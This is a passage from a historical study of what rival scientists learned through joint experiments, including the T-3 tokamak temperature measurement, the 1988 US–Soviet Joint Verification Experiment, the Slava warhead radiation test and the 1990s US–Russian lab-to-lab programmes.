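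The breakthrough came on 22 July, when Robinson noted that the signal "Indicates Te=1 K eV", an electron temperature of 1,000 electronvolts (eV), or about 11.6 million degrees. By early August the team had fired its laser into about 88 plasma discharges, and most of the temperatures it measured were around 10 million degrees. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in *Nature* that November, gave temperatures of 100 to 1,000 eV and densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre. The results agreed with those from other techniques wherever the team could compare them directly.

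The effect on American research was quick. Earlier that year, Artsimovich had said that if he were advising the US government, he would wait a year or two to be sure of the tokamak results. But Princeton decided at once to convert its main stellarator into a tokamak, which matched T-3's results six months later, according to ITER. The builders' 1971 paper, listed in Fusion Energy Base's *ST*, has "from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months" in its title.

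Other laboratories followed in what Dean, in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*, calls an "international stampede". In 1987 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described the tokamak as the main concept in all four of the world's major fusion programmes since the late 1960s. Research in the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan had kept the stellarator alive, and good results there were drawing the United States back to it. The British measurement had established that T-3 was hot, but not that tokamaks would make the best reactors.

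In one respect, the British visit was more like an arms inspection than like the sapphire work, because outsiders used their own instrument to check a figure the hosts had declared. But few inspectors could expect a host to let them cut windows in a prized machine and then run it for them dozens of times. Using British equipment also made the result easier to pass on. Physicists at Princeton could examine a spectrum and a published method, whereas Donald's confidence in Chekhov depended largely on having worked beside him.

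The visitors also learned about their hosts' judgement. Forrest remembered that most of the equipment "looked rather crude", though the visitors occasionally noticed a sophisticated item that they took to be military. Valery Chuyanov, who was then at the Kurchatov, told ITER that the Soviet team had deliberately announced lower figures in 1968 than its instruments had shown. If so, the team had been more careful than its critics supposed, even with simple instruments.

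### Learning from papers

In a project called LIGA, Los Alamos copied Pavlovskii's explosive-driven generator from his papers alone. The copy fell short of his figures in one respect, and the builders could not tell whether the fault lay in his papers or in their own work. The Western sapphire groups were in much the same position before 1998. The copy did beat his figures in another respect, which at least suggests that he had not inflated all of them.

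When a Los Alamos scientist presented some of the results at a conference in 1983, Pavlovskii was in the audience and asked awkward questions. According to Los Alamos Science, Fowler finally interrupted to admit that they had copied Pavlovskii's generator to see whether it worked as well as he claimed. Pavlovskii knew where a copy was likely to go wrong, which readers of his papers did not know. Years later, when American scientists visited his laboratory, he asked why they hadn't simply ordered a generator from him. The joint experiments of the 1990s gave them a chance to watch his team operate the original.

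Still, papers can reveal much about a rival's competence. John Shaner, who worked on shock waves at Los Alamos, had followed Soviet research in his field since the 1960s. He said the two sides "had a pretty good idea of the quality of work" long before they met, because they were reading each other's papers and working on similar problems. A specialist can also often guess what a rival is doing by asking what he would do himself. When governments declassified fusion research in 1958, Smirnov says, the secret programmes turned out to have been moving in almost identical directions, apparently without any leaks.

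Even a bare report of success can help a rival, provided that it is true. A physicist told Collins that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to start that nobody would believe in them without knowing that they worked, but "once you know it will go you can do it." Joint work is most useful when outsiders cannot tell whether to believe such a report or how much effort the success took.

### When the host would rather look weak

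In the sapphire and T-3 cases, the hosts wanted outsiders to believe them. Artsimovich hoped for money to build a larger tokamak, and the sapphire group had spent two decades reporting a result that others could not match. The fusion scientists also had little to lose by being open. The Soviet programme had begun in 1950 with ideas from Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, who were then working on hydrogen bombs and pointed out that their proposed reactor could produce tritium, a bomb ingredient. But according to Smirnov, by 1958 scientists could see no defence use for the magnetic machines themselves.

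A host may instead want its rival to underestimate it, and in the sapphire experiment this would have been easy. An experimenter could have produced a low reading just by using steel wire and a less suitable grease, as the Glasgow group had been doing in good faith. Visitors could not have inferred deception from the poor result, because honest laboratories had been getting poor results for years. Bringing their own instruments would not have solved this problem. The British laser could expose an exaggerated temperature on T-3, but if the hosts had chosen to run only cool plasmas, it would have measured those correctly without revealing that the machine could run hotter.

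It is harder to hide skill while doing real work. Chekhov spent 90 hours in the Glasgow laboratory in one week. To seem less able than he was, he would have had to suggest plausible but unhelpful changes all week in front of people who understood the apparatus, and suppress good habits whose importance he might not have recognised himself. This suggests that shared practice reveals more than a demonstration does, even with a reluctant host. But neither case tests this, since nobody in Moscow was trying to look incompetent.

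A reluctant host would probably not ask its scientists to pretend to be less skilled, because it could assign a weaker team or choose an easier task. The visitors would then judge the people they worked with accurately but learn little about the host's best scientists. The host could also put subjects off limits. At the 1989 conference where Chernyshev suggested a joint experiment, he was apparently not allowed to discuss fusion with Americans, although he would talk about generators. Fowler's colleagues learned from his refusal that fusion was sensitive, which they might have guessed, but they did not learn how far the Soviet work had advanced.

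The sapphire physicists had a smaller version of the same problem. Early Russian work on sapphire had served the guidance systems of cruise missiles, and the Moscow group hinted that its crystals might have been specially developed for military purposes but did not clarify this. For years, Western scientists therefore could not tell whether the Russians were more skilled or had better sapphire. The 1999 test on an American-grown crystal showed that a Q above 10⁸ did not require special Russian material, but it could not show whether the Soviet military had grown something better.

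## Joint experiments that tested inspection methods

Scientists from rival states can also use joint work to test whether a proposed inspection method works and whether the host can tolerate it. The fullest example is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet weapons scientists measured two nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site. The experiment grew out of a long dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its 150-kiloton limit.

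### The limit and the accusations

The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow in 1974. Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect in 1976. The US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, but both governments said they were complying in the meantime.

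Each side watched the other's tests from far away, using the seismic waves that an underground explosion sends through the Earth. To turn the size of the waves into a yield, US analysts used a formula of the form

M = A + B log *q* + correction

where M is the seismic magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from past tests. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Most of the past tests had taken place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries the waves better, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. The error could be large. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

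From 1976 the US Air Force's monitors reported Soviet tests well over the limit, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the monitors' scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. Van der Vink and Paine blame this decision for the public US charges of "likely" Soviet violations in the 1980s. The Soviets made charges too, and by the middle of the decade, according to Los Alamos Science, the two sides had about 160 claims of cheating on file in Geneva.

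Seismic yield estimates also have random error. US officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which means that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, though some officials spoke as if the Soviets could conduct one without being caught. Even a 200-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less only about one time in five, and this would happen for both of two such tests about one time in 25.

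In the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study of seismic monitoring, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above the limit. About as many American tests had estimates above it when analysts measured them the same way. This is roughly the pattern to expect if both countries often tested close to the limit without breaking it.

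### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

American seismologists could have corrected for the Soviet rock more confidently if they had been able to study it. In May 1986 a private US environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the test site. Cochran (2011) recounts in *The Black Sea Experiment* how he organised the work for the NRDC with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The first of three stations opened in July 1986, and Soviet and American seismologists ran them together.

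In 1987 the partners set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons beside the test site. Since they knew the size of each charge, they could work out how well the local rock carried seismic waves. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a 10-ton blast, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. Three US congressmen came to watch, and Velikhov then took them to see the disputed radar at Krasnoyarsk.

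The Soviets got the same access in return. In the spring of 1988 they helped run three stations around the Nevada Test Site. Velikhov watched one station pick up a blast 130 miles away and told the Americans beside him, "The Soviets are watching", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*.

These results were more useful for detecting small secret explosions than for measuring large ones, because a 10-ton blast is 15,000 times smaller than a 150-kiloton test. Seismologists also disagreed over how far they could apply results from one area to the rest of the Soviet Union. But the project showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its territory. The White House nevertheless rejected a congressional proposal for 12 official stations, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union. A group of US universities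 made its own agreement with the Academy in 1988 and had 11 stations working in the former Soviet Union by 1993.

The joint work at these stations made it easier to interpret signals that each side could already collect from a distance, but it did not put an inspector at the test site.

### CORRTEX

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a second hole about ten metres from the hole holding the nuclear device. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable, and equipment on the surface records how fast the cable shortens. Scientists can calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

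The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. That accuracy required careful measurement, because at a depth of 700 metres an error of one metre in the distance from the explosion to the cable's crushing point could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods could do about as well once calibrated for the Soviet site. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, since the host has to announce the explosion and let foreigners install the cable.

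Van der Vink and Paine argue that some US officials liked CORRTEX because the two governments would make less progress towards banning all tests as long as they argued about measuring large, legal ones. Paine worked for the NRDC, which favoured a complete ban and had helped to run the seismic stations, so he was hardly neutral. But the article quotes a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban regarded the method's limitations "as virtues".

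In Geneva the Soviets proposed seismic methods and the Americans proposed CORRTEX. Don Eilers of Los Alamos, who had helped develop CORRTEX, recalled that the delegations basically looked at one another across the table for a year and a half. The two foreign ministers ended the deadlock in September 1987 by proposing negotiations on a joint trial. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library 1988), the Americans aimed to help the Soviets accept the routine use of CORRTEX.

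### Kearsarge and Shagan

In January 1988, a delegation of 20 became the first Americans to visit a Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk. Armed guards surrounded their hotel, and the visitors complained that the guards had stopped them about 50 yards short of the agreed walking distance. A Soviet delegation went to Nevada later that month. Technicians from both countries worked together there from April until at least August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

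The two teams first had to agree on how rock at the site of the explosion responded to shock. They tested samples and used the results to build theoretical models. John Shaner, the Los Alamos shock-wave physicist, recalled some worry that the two sides' models would differ too much for them to agree on a yield. The teams compared their first experimental results in July, and everyone was relieved at how closely they matched.

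The Americans fired the first shot, Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, told Phippen (*Doomed to Cooperate*, 2020) that his laboratory had picked a device with a yield very close to the 150-kiloton limit. As he sat across from the Soviet visitors in the control room, he worried that the yield would go well over the limit, and worried even more that the device would fail to explode, which would have shown the Soviets an American weapon that did not work.

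The device worked, and when the teams exchanged their cable data several weeks later, Eilers found that the measurements agreed well. The seismic data did not match as well. Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX had measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. The State Department insisted that the test had complied.

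If those figures are right, the CORRTEX reading of 163 was 1.16 times 140, well within the claimed factor of 1.3, so the method had not failed and nobody had necessarily cheated. But the United States' preferred method had produced the same kind of apparent violation that the United States had been citing against the Soviet Union.

The Soviets fired the second shot, Shagan, at Semipalatinsk in September, and the two sides' cable data again agreed. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated its yield at 118 kilotons using four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. Outside scientists could not check this estimate against the official figure at the time because the US government refused to release that figure, although van der Vink and Paine say the Soviets had given permission.

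### Keeping secrets out of the cables

A sensing cable placed close to a nuclear device can pick up classified information as well as the shock wave. After the two shots, American and Soviet specialists spent many months designing devices to block the classified information, a form of managed access built into the equipment. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical group and had since become a deputy minister, still spent three days on the details in October 1990.

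The governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol provided for both seismic monitoring and CORRTEX-type measurements, so each side got its preferred method. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls the data from the joint experiment key to the treaty's entry into force.

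Van der Vink and Paine would give the experiment less credit. In their view, the treaty was already verifiable, and the main obstacle was that US administrations were reluctant to restrict testing further. On that reading, the experiment mostly removed a political excuse. That may well be true of the dispute over accuracy, but once the two governments chose on-site measurement, they needed a way to protect their designs, and their weapons scientists had to work it out together.

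The Americans never used the new rights on a Soviet test, because the last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, nearly seven weeks before the treaty entered into force. The two sides instead applied the procedures to three American tests, including one in 1992 at which Russian scientists made their own yield measurement with cables.

### What the visitors noticed

Mikhailov shipped two 7-gigahertz oscilloscopes to Nevada. Eilers said the Americans had nothing similar. He also said the instruments' bandwidth exceeded what the agreement allowed, because they could have recorded classified details of the device's performance. He thought Mikhailov had sent them "just to shake up everybody" and to prove that Soviet technology was good. Mikhailov was keen to show one to Hecker in the Soviet instrument trailer.

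The oscilloscopes gave the Americans only a lower bound on Soviet electronics, because the Soviets had brought them to Nevada as showpieces and the Americans could not tell how common such equipment was in Soviet laboratories. The Soviets learned that the drilling equipment at the Nevada site could make holes ten feet across, while they could manage only three feet at their own site.

Hecker (2017) writes that during the months at the test sites, the visitors also began to learn which laboratories the Soviet scientists really worked for, which cover stories had long hidden. Mikhailov told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee for targeting American cities, and that it made a difference now that he could "place faces at those targets". Mikhailov later called the personal contact the main result of the experiment, and it led to the laboratory partnerships of the 1990s.

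Still, Hecker told Phippen that the Americans could best assess Soviet scientists when visiting their laboratories in 1992, which suggests that joint work can reveal less than a visit. The 1988 experiment lasted much longer than a tour, but both countries already knew how to measure an explosion, and the task gave the Soviets little chance to show what else they could do.

### The warhead on the Slava

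Cochran and Velikhov next tested whether radiation detectors could verify limits on nuclear weapons at sea. Sea-launched cruise missiles were holding up talks on a strategic arms treaty because nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy let the NRDC's scientists measure the radiation from a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. Cochran later heard that Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of Arzamas-16, had strongly objected and that Gorbachev had overruled him.

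The Soviet navy had removed every missile but one. The Americans placed a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. This kind of detector can identify radioactive isotopes by the energies of the gamma rays they emit. The Soviets allowed only ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit, but the team recorded about 24 minutes of data by adding time for "setup and calibration".

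Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main materials of nuclear weapons. They estimated that they could have identified both from up to about four metres above the warhead, but that from the side of the launch tube they could have detected the uranium only within about 1.5 metres. Heavy shielding could have hidden the warhead, though an inspector might have noticed the shielding.

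The spectrum also showed traces of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature, so the Soviets must have recycled uranium from their reactors for use in weapons. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) add in *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* that the uranium was more uniformly enriched than they had expected from their simple models.

According to both articles, the measurements gave away no sensitive design information. Fetter and colleagues had tried to fit models of a warhead to the data and found that many different designs matched, including some with twice as much plutonium as others. But Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this conclusion, and Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, had compared the spectrum with a library of American designs and concluded that the warhead was a two-stage weapon of a particular type. Cochran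 did not think that this harmed Soviet security, but it suggests that a host cannot judge what a measurement gives away without knowing what the visitor already knows. The Americans had also published the spectrum, and Cochran suspects that Chinese scientists analysed it too.

The Soviet teams brought their own detectors. One Soviet academician had claimed that such detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. His institute's truck-mounted detector had reportedly located the warhead from 40 feet when the ship was in port, but it failed from the shore at Yalta. An experiment in front of rivals can therefore expose an exaggerated claim, even one made by the hosts.

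A helicopter with a large neutron detector did much better. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and looked for a signal above a threshold. At about 30 metres, the zone with the warhead gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres, the signal barely exceeded the threshold, with 2.9 counts a second against 2.7.

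The Soviet paper disclosed that the navy had used the same system on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979 and detected nuclear weapons on some of them. Cochran later heard at the Kurchatov Institute that the system could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. The Black Sea test could not confirm that because it involved only one warhead, in a known place.

Although the detectors worked, no inspection agreement followed. The US Navy refused as a matter of policy to say which ships carried nuclear weapons, and it opposed any Soviet inspection of them. That September the two governments set the cruise missile problem aside so that the strategic arms talks could proceed. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, and both countries did so over about the next two years without a treaty or joint verification.

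### Preparing for inspection

None of these experiments could have replaced inspection, because the hosts chose what the visitors measured. The Soviet Navy picked the ship and the warhead, and each government picked the device for its own explosion. A government could have taken part in every experiment while cheating elsewhere. The experiments are much better evidence that joint work can make inspection possible. Inspecting a weapon at close range requires a method that convinces the visitor and protects the host. Neither can design it alone, because only the visitor knows what would convince it and only the host knows what it needs to protect.

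In 2007, Britain and Norway began working together on how inspectors might verify the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. The two countries are allies rather than rivals, but only Britain has nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries acquire them. British scientists therefore could not show the Norwegians a warhead and explain what to look for.

In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the partners swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country taking apart a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. This gave the Norwegians practice in protecting secrets and the British a sense of how little an inspector may get to see.

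The two countries also built an "information barrier", a sealed instrument that measures gamma rays and shows only a green or red light. Such a device would have kept the full spectrum of the *Slava*'s warhead from Livermore. But the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged it to show green, and the host has to trust that the inspector has not hidden a recorder inside. Designing it together helps, because both sides know what every part is for. The British and Norwegians had little reason to deceive each other, and their cobalt source contained no secrets, whereas rivals measuring a real warhead would presumably want to take the instrument apart.

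## US–Russian work between nuclear weapons laboratories, 1992–2014

The Soviet scientists who came to Nevada for the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988 hoped to keep working with the Americans. Over a meal at the test site, Vadim Simonenko of Chelyabinsk-70, the second Soviet weapons design laboratory, tried to persuade Hecker that the two sides should do underground experiments together purely for the science. Soviet scientists made several more offers over the next three years, including a list of 13 possible topics, according to Los Alamos Science. Los Alamos sent Washington a step-by-step plan in December 1990, but the National Security Council was busy with the Gulf War and did not respond for about nine months.

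The US government changed its position because of the Soviet collapse. On 16 December 1991 the US energy secretary, Admiral James Watkins, asked the directors of his laboratories how to keep Soviet bomb designers from going to work for countries such as Iran and Iraq. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Soviet laboratories, and Watkins told him to do it. The direct projects that followed, known as lab-to-lab work, continued in some form until 2014. There is an unusually full record from them of what rival weapons scientists can learn about each other, although most of the witnesses were participants who wanted the work to continue.

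### The directors' visits

The two Russian directors came to the United States in February 1992, and the mood at most of their meetings was formal and even suspicious. Steve Younger, a Los Alamos physicist who soon took charge of the joint experiments, was more impressed by a lecture from Pavlovskii, which covered reactors, plasmas, lasers and pulsed power. Younger thought Pavlovskii spoke like someone who had worked extensively in each of these fields.

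Later that month Hecker and the Livermore director, John Nuckolls, went to Russia. Hecker asked his hosts how they would find out, within a couple of hours, whether all their plutonium was still there, and got a "stony silence". At Arzamas-16 the hosts said they did their plutonium work elsewhere. At Chelyabinsk-70 the visitors toured a plutonium laboratory directly above the tritium laboratory, and Hecker could see that it would have failed the inspection his own laboratory had just been through.

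The Russians said they wanted collaboration rather than charity. They also expected working with Los Alamos to raise their standing with their own government, which was cutting their funds.

Joseph Pilat, a nonproliferation specialist at Los Alamos, warned in 1996 against "reading the future back into the past" in accounts of this cooperation. He believed that Soviet scientists had kept largely within a narrow government agenda until the failed coup of 1991 and the Soviet collapse. The earlier contacts partly support him. Mikhailov had needed many discussions, including two with Gorbachev's deputy, to bring an American delegation to Arzamas-16 for one day in 1990. Pilat's colleague Paul White agreed that the scientists had been moving in a different direction from their government, but he argued that their friendships let the laboratories act quickly once politics allowed it.

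### A generator at Arzamas-16

When Younger's team arrived at Arzamas-16 in June 1992, the director, Vladimir Belugin, told them he was tired of Americans who made promises and delivered nothing. He said the meeting would be their last unless it produced something substantive. By Friday the two sides had chosen six topics in pulsed power and agreed to do experiments on two of them.

In October they signed contracts for Los Alamos to pay $100,000 for a test of Chernyshev's large generator at Arzamas-16 and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, which the partners would fire in New Mexico. Copying one of Pavlovskii's designs a decade earlier had cost Los Alamos almost $300,000. The Energy Department approved the deal but provided no money, so Los Alamos used its own research budget. It paid only for finished work, partly to answer critics who feared that the money would go to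 Russian weapons or the Communist Party.

The Russians postponed the first experiment shortly before its planned date in August 1993. Younger lost his temper and flew over anyway. As a consolation, his hosts took the Americans to the device assembly area, one of the most closely guarded parts of the laboratory, to see the generator, a ten-foot column. The visitors could look at it as closely as they liked, but they were not allowed to look at anything else. When one American stood on a chair to see the top, a technician picked him up by the knees to give him a better view. A ring of large technicians surrounded the group and bumped into anyone who moved even 20 feet away from the generator.

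They fired it in September, with American instruments attached. The next month eight Russians went to Los Alamos and became the first Russians to do experiments inside its security fence. The joint team used a Pavlovskii generator and some American generators to measure how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor could withstand before it stopped superconducting.

Arms inspectors would have had no reason to visit Chernyshev's generator, because it was not a weapon and no treaty limited it. The Americans measured its performance themselves and saw its builders at work. That was good evidence about how skilled these members of the weapons complex were, but it did not show how well Russian warheads worked.

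The Americans may have learned more of political importance from conversations outside the experiment. They already knew from newspapers that Russia was poor, but on their visits they learned that the poverty had reached the people who designed its hydrogen bombs. Russian scientists had missed pay cheques, and Younger recalled that the parent of a diabetic child might be unable to buy insulin. On the August visit, Belugin took him aside with only an interpreter present and said that the government was not paying regular salaries and that the laboratory would have to do something else if America did not help. Belugin was asking for money, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But the Americans had seen signs of hardship on several visits, and the number of people in Russia's nuclear ministry later fell from about a million to between 700,000 and 800,000.

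Younger passed on Belugin's warning to Senator Pete Domenici, who told the Senate that the United States was driving the Russians "into the hands of the Chinese". Congress then provided $35 million for partnerships between former Soviet weapons institutes and American industry. The scientists' information had reached people who could act on it, though it helped that the message supported a programme the scientists wanted.

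### Plutonium that nobody had counted

The larger government programme had begun in November 1991, when Congress redirected $400 million of defence money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. It became known as Nunn-Lugar after the two senators behind it. Within a few years it was helping to destroy missiles and silos, but its work on guarding and accounting for nuclear material stalled. Russian officials would not admit to a problem, and the Pentagon wanted to spend the money in the United States.

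Two Los Alamos specialists, Ron Augustson and Mark Mullen, worked with three counterparts from Arzamas-16 to design the accounting system for a planned storage site. They gradually learned from the Russians that Soviet plants kept an enormous set of paper records that nobody checked. Each plant had to make a certain number of weapons from a certain amount of material. If it used less plutonium than expected, it put the rest aside in case it was needed later, and after a while the staff could lose track of where it was. By 1993 the Americans understood that Russia did not have a good idea of how much weapons material it had at any given place.

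Getting a senior official to say so took longer. In June 1994 Hecker and Belugin drove out through the double fence around Arzamas-16 to visit a convent. Hecker asked how Belugin knew that nobody was leaving with plutonium in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen, because the consequences would be grave. Hecker kept pressing, and Belugin admitted, "It's a problem," more than two years after Hecker had first asked about plutonium.

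Treaty inspectors would have struggled to learn this. No treaty gave Americans the right to audit Russia's weapons plutonium. Inspection also normally starts with the host's declaration, which here would have been wrong even if the host was honest. Inspectors who found less plutonium than the records listed could not easily have told theft from concealment or bad bookkeeping. The Russian scientists could explain how the gaps arose.

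This knowledge soon led to a joint programme. In the spring of 1994, just after facing criticism in Congress over reported thefts of nuclear material, Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, asked Hecker what he wanted to do and found $2 million for it. Younger then telephoned Radi Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16 and later its director, and the Russian side approved the programme over a weekend. By January 1995 the partners had a working demonstration of a modern accounting system for nuclear material, with half its equipment from each country.

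Annual spending had risen to $45 million by 1996. A chronology in Los Alamos Science attributes all of it to the lab-to-lab programme, but Augustson says in the same issue that the lab-to-lab work had $5 million, a programme with Russia's nuclear regulator $10 million and a government programme at civilian institutes $30 million. The chronology's figure is probably the total for all three.

As the work spread, the Americans saw more weaknesses firsthand. At a reactor at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow that held a lot of highly enriched uranium, they found a guard without a rifle. Some of the institute's windows had no bars. But some Russian sites took the American equipment without letting the Americans in to install it, which critics in Washington called a failure. This may have made little difference to the risk of theft, since a detector can work whoever installs it, but it meant the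 Americans learned very little about those sites.

### The warhead safety exchange

In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a separate meeting about dismantling warheads. They said the work was going to plan, but some issues might slow it and some cooperation could help. White passed the request to Washington. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* includes recollections of what followed from 11 American and 11 Russian participants.

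The laboratories began working together before their governments signed a formal agreement. Sandia, the US laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, set up a $1 million fund and began holding symposia with the Russians. By the end of September 1993 it had 40 small projects under way. The two governments signed the agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, in December 1994 and renewed it in 2000.

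In June 2000, John Ruminer of Los Alamos led a delegation of American weapons engineers to Arzamas-16 for a workshop on warhead dismantlement. Most of them had never met their Russian counterparts. They left confident that Russian safety procedures were as rigorous as their own and that the paperwork was just as onerous. They based this view on talks and discussions, not on watching a warhead being taken apart. Specialists can learn a lot from how a colleague answers detailed questions, but actual practice in the factory may be worse than the procedures described to visitors.

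Livermore specialists told the Russians how they used a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to remove high explosive stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians could use this immediately, and one of them announced that the United States "has given us a gift".

In another project, Sandia and its Moscow counterpart, the VNIIA institute, each built a system to monitor a warhead inside its container. They swapped systems, tested them and found that the two did much the same job. Specialists from the Russian defence ministry's nuclear weapons directorate later joined trials of the Russian system in storage, on a road vehicle and on a train. These exchanges gave each side direct evidence of how well the other could engineer such equipment.

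Some of what the Russians learned made America look less formidable. Yuri Barmakov, VNIIA's director, had assumed that American laboratories used only ultramodern equipment. At Oak Ridge in 1993 he noticed mid-1980s computers, and when he asked why nobody had replaced them, his hosts said they worked well enough. Two years later Sandia's president told him over lunch that he was flying to Washington the next day to press for money for a project. Arms inspectors seldom have such conversations with a laboratory's president, and a treaty declaration would not mention his budget problems.

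Olga Vorontsova of Arzamas-16 said the Russian side divided information into three categories: what it could not exchange under any condition, what it could exchange only with Americans, and what it could give to anyone. The warhead exchange mostly dealt with the second category. After the renewal in 2000, however, the partners began studying how outsiders might confirm that a country was dismantling its warheads. Rodion Voznyuk's laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, developed a model that could help train inspectors, but the authorities refused to allow joint computer modelling of dismantlement itself. Voznyuk said it was hard to keep work on such a subject conceptual, because "you have to get specific."

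In 2003 Russian officials told his laboratory to sign no new contracts, and the agreement lapsed in 2005. The participants also blame American demands over legal liability, the arrival of non-weapons laboratories, and a loss of focus. Still, the exchange ran into serious trouble as it moved closer to what an inspector would need to see. The scientists seem to have faced the same trade-off between openness and security that limits treaty inspection. Their methods for monitoring dismantlement worked, but according to White, neither government has ever used them in practice.

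Money may have affected Russian openness too. Barmakov admitted that his institute began with two motives, "curiosity and materialistic interest", when even small contracts were a great help. As its finances improved, its interest shifted to the science, but by then the contacts were slowing. This fits the objection that Russia opened its laboratories because it was poor, but doesn't prove it, because American funding and enthusiasm were declining in the same years.

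### Clinton's directive on cooperation

Two of the aims of this work, safer warheads and a better view of the Russian programme, appear in PDD/NSC-47, the directive that President Clinton issued in March 1996. The Clinton Presidential Library later released the text. Irvin Lindemuth, the former Los Alamos official, quotes it in *Removing a Roadblock to the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reset*, his 2010 letter to the *Nonproliferation Review*. Clinton gave four reasons why cooperation would serve the United States:

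- It would add to transparency and help Russia maintain and reduce its stockpile safely during a period of political and economic change. It would also help with the safety of the American stockpile.
- It would sustain the scientific competence of the people responsible for confidence in both countries' stockpiles.
- It would advance other US aims, such as getting Russia to accept and comply with a "true zero yield" test ban, which would forbid even the smallest nuclear explosion.
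- It would improve American understanding of Russia's nuclear weapons programme.

Clinton approved three areas of work: computations, experiments and materials; warhead safety and security; and ways of monitoring the test ban. Scientists could use each other's lasers, pulsed-power machines and facilities for studying how materials behave under explosive shock. All the work had to be unclassified and consistent with US atomic energy law. He prohibited anything that could directly help to design a nuclear weapon or improve its military performance. Americans could discuss topics outside the approved areas to make sure they understood what the Russians wanted.

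Under a test ban, a government can't explode a warhead to see whether it works, so it has to rely on experiments, calculations and the judgement of its scientists. If Russian scientists lost confidence in their ageing warheads, they would have a strong reason to press for new tests. In December 1995 Jerry Freedman, then at the Pentagon, asked Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy minister of atomic energy, what worried him most about maintaining the stockpile without testing. Ryabev answered "People", explaining that warheads would change subtly over time and that scientists who had never designed or tested one would not recognise which changes mattered.

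This was a frank answer about a weakness that both countries shared. An inspector could not have discovered that weakness by counting missiles. However, Freedman heard the answer in a meeting between officials, not during a joint experiment.

Lindemuth, who had worked on the collaboration from the start, thought the United States largely wasted the opportunity. He wrote that spending on projects under the directive was far below $10 million a year and never enough to meet the directive's goals. Mistrust had begun before Clinton signed the directive. In August 1995, while Clinton was telling President Boris Yeltsin that he wanted more lab-to-lab contact, the US Energy Department rejected a proposal for joint fusion research from Mikhailov, Velikhov, Ilkaev and Khariton. Mikhailov had written that American acceptance would give both peoples "tangible evidence" that weapons designers were turning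 to peaceful work. The United States then failed to carry out agreements for much wider cooperation and cut back Russian access to American facilities. Russian leaders believed that the United States had promised them fast computers, but the State and Commerce Departments did not permit the export.

Lindemuth feared that such disappointments made Russia more likely to return to testing. He was arguing for his own programme, but Freedman, who handled it from Washington, also describes shrinking funds and lasting resentment over the computers.

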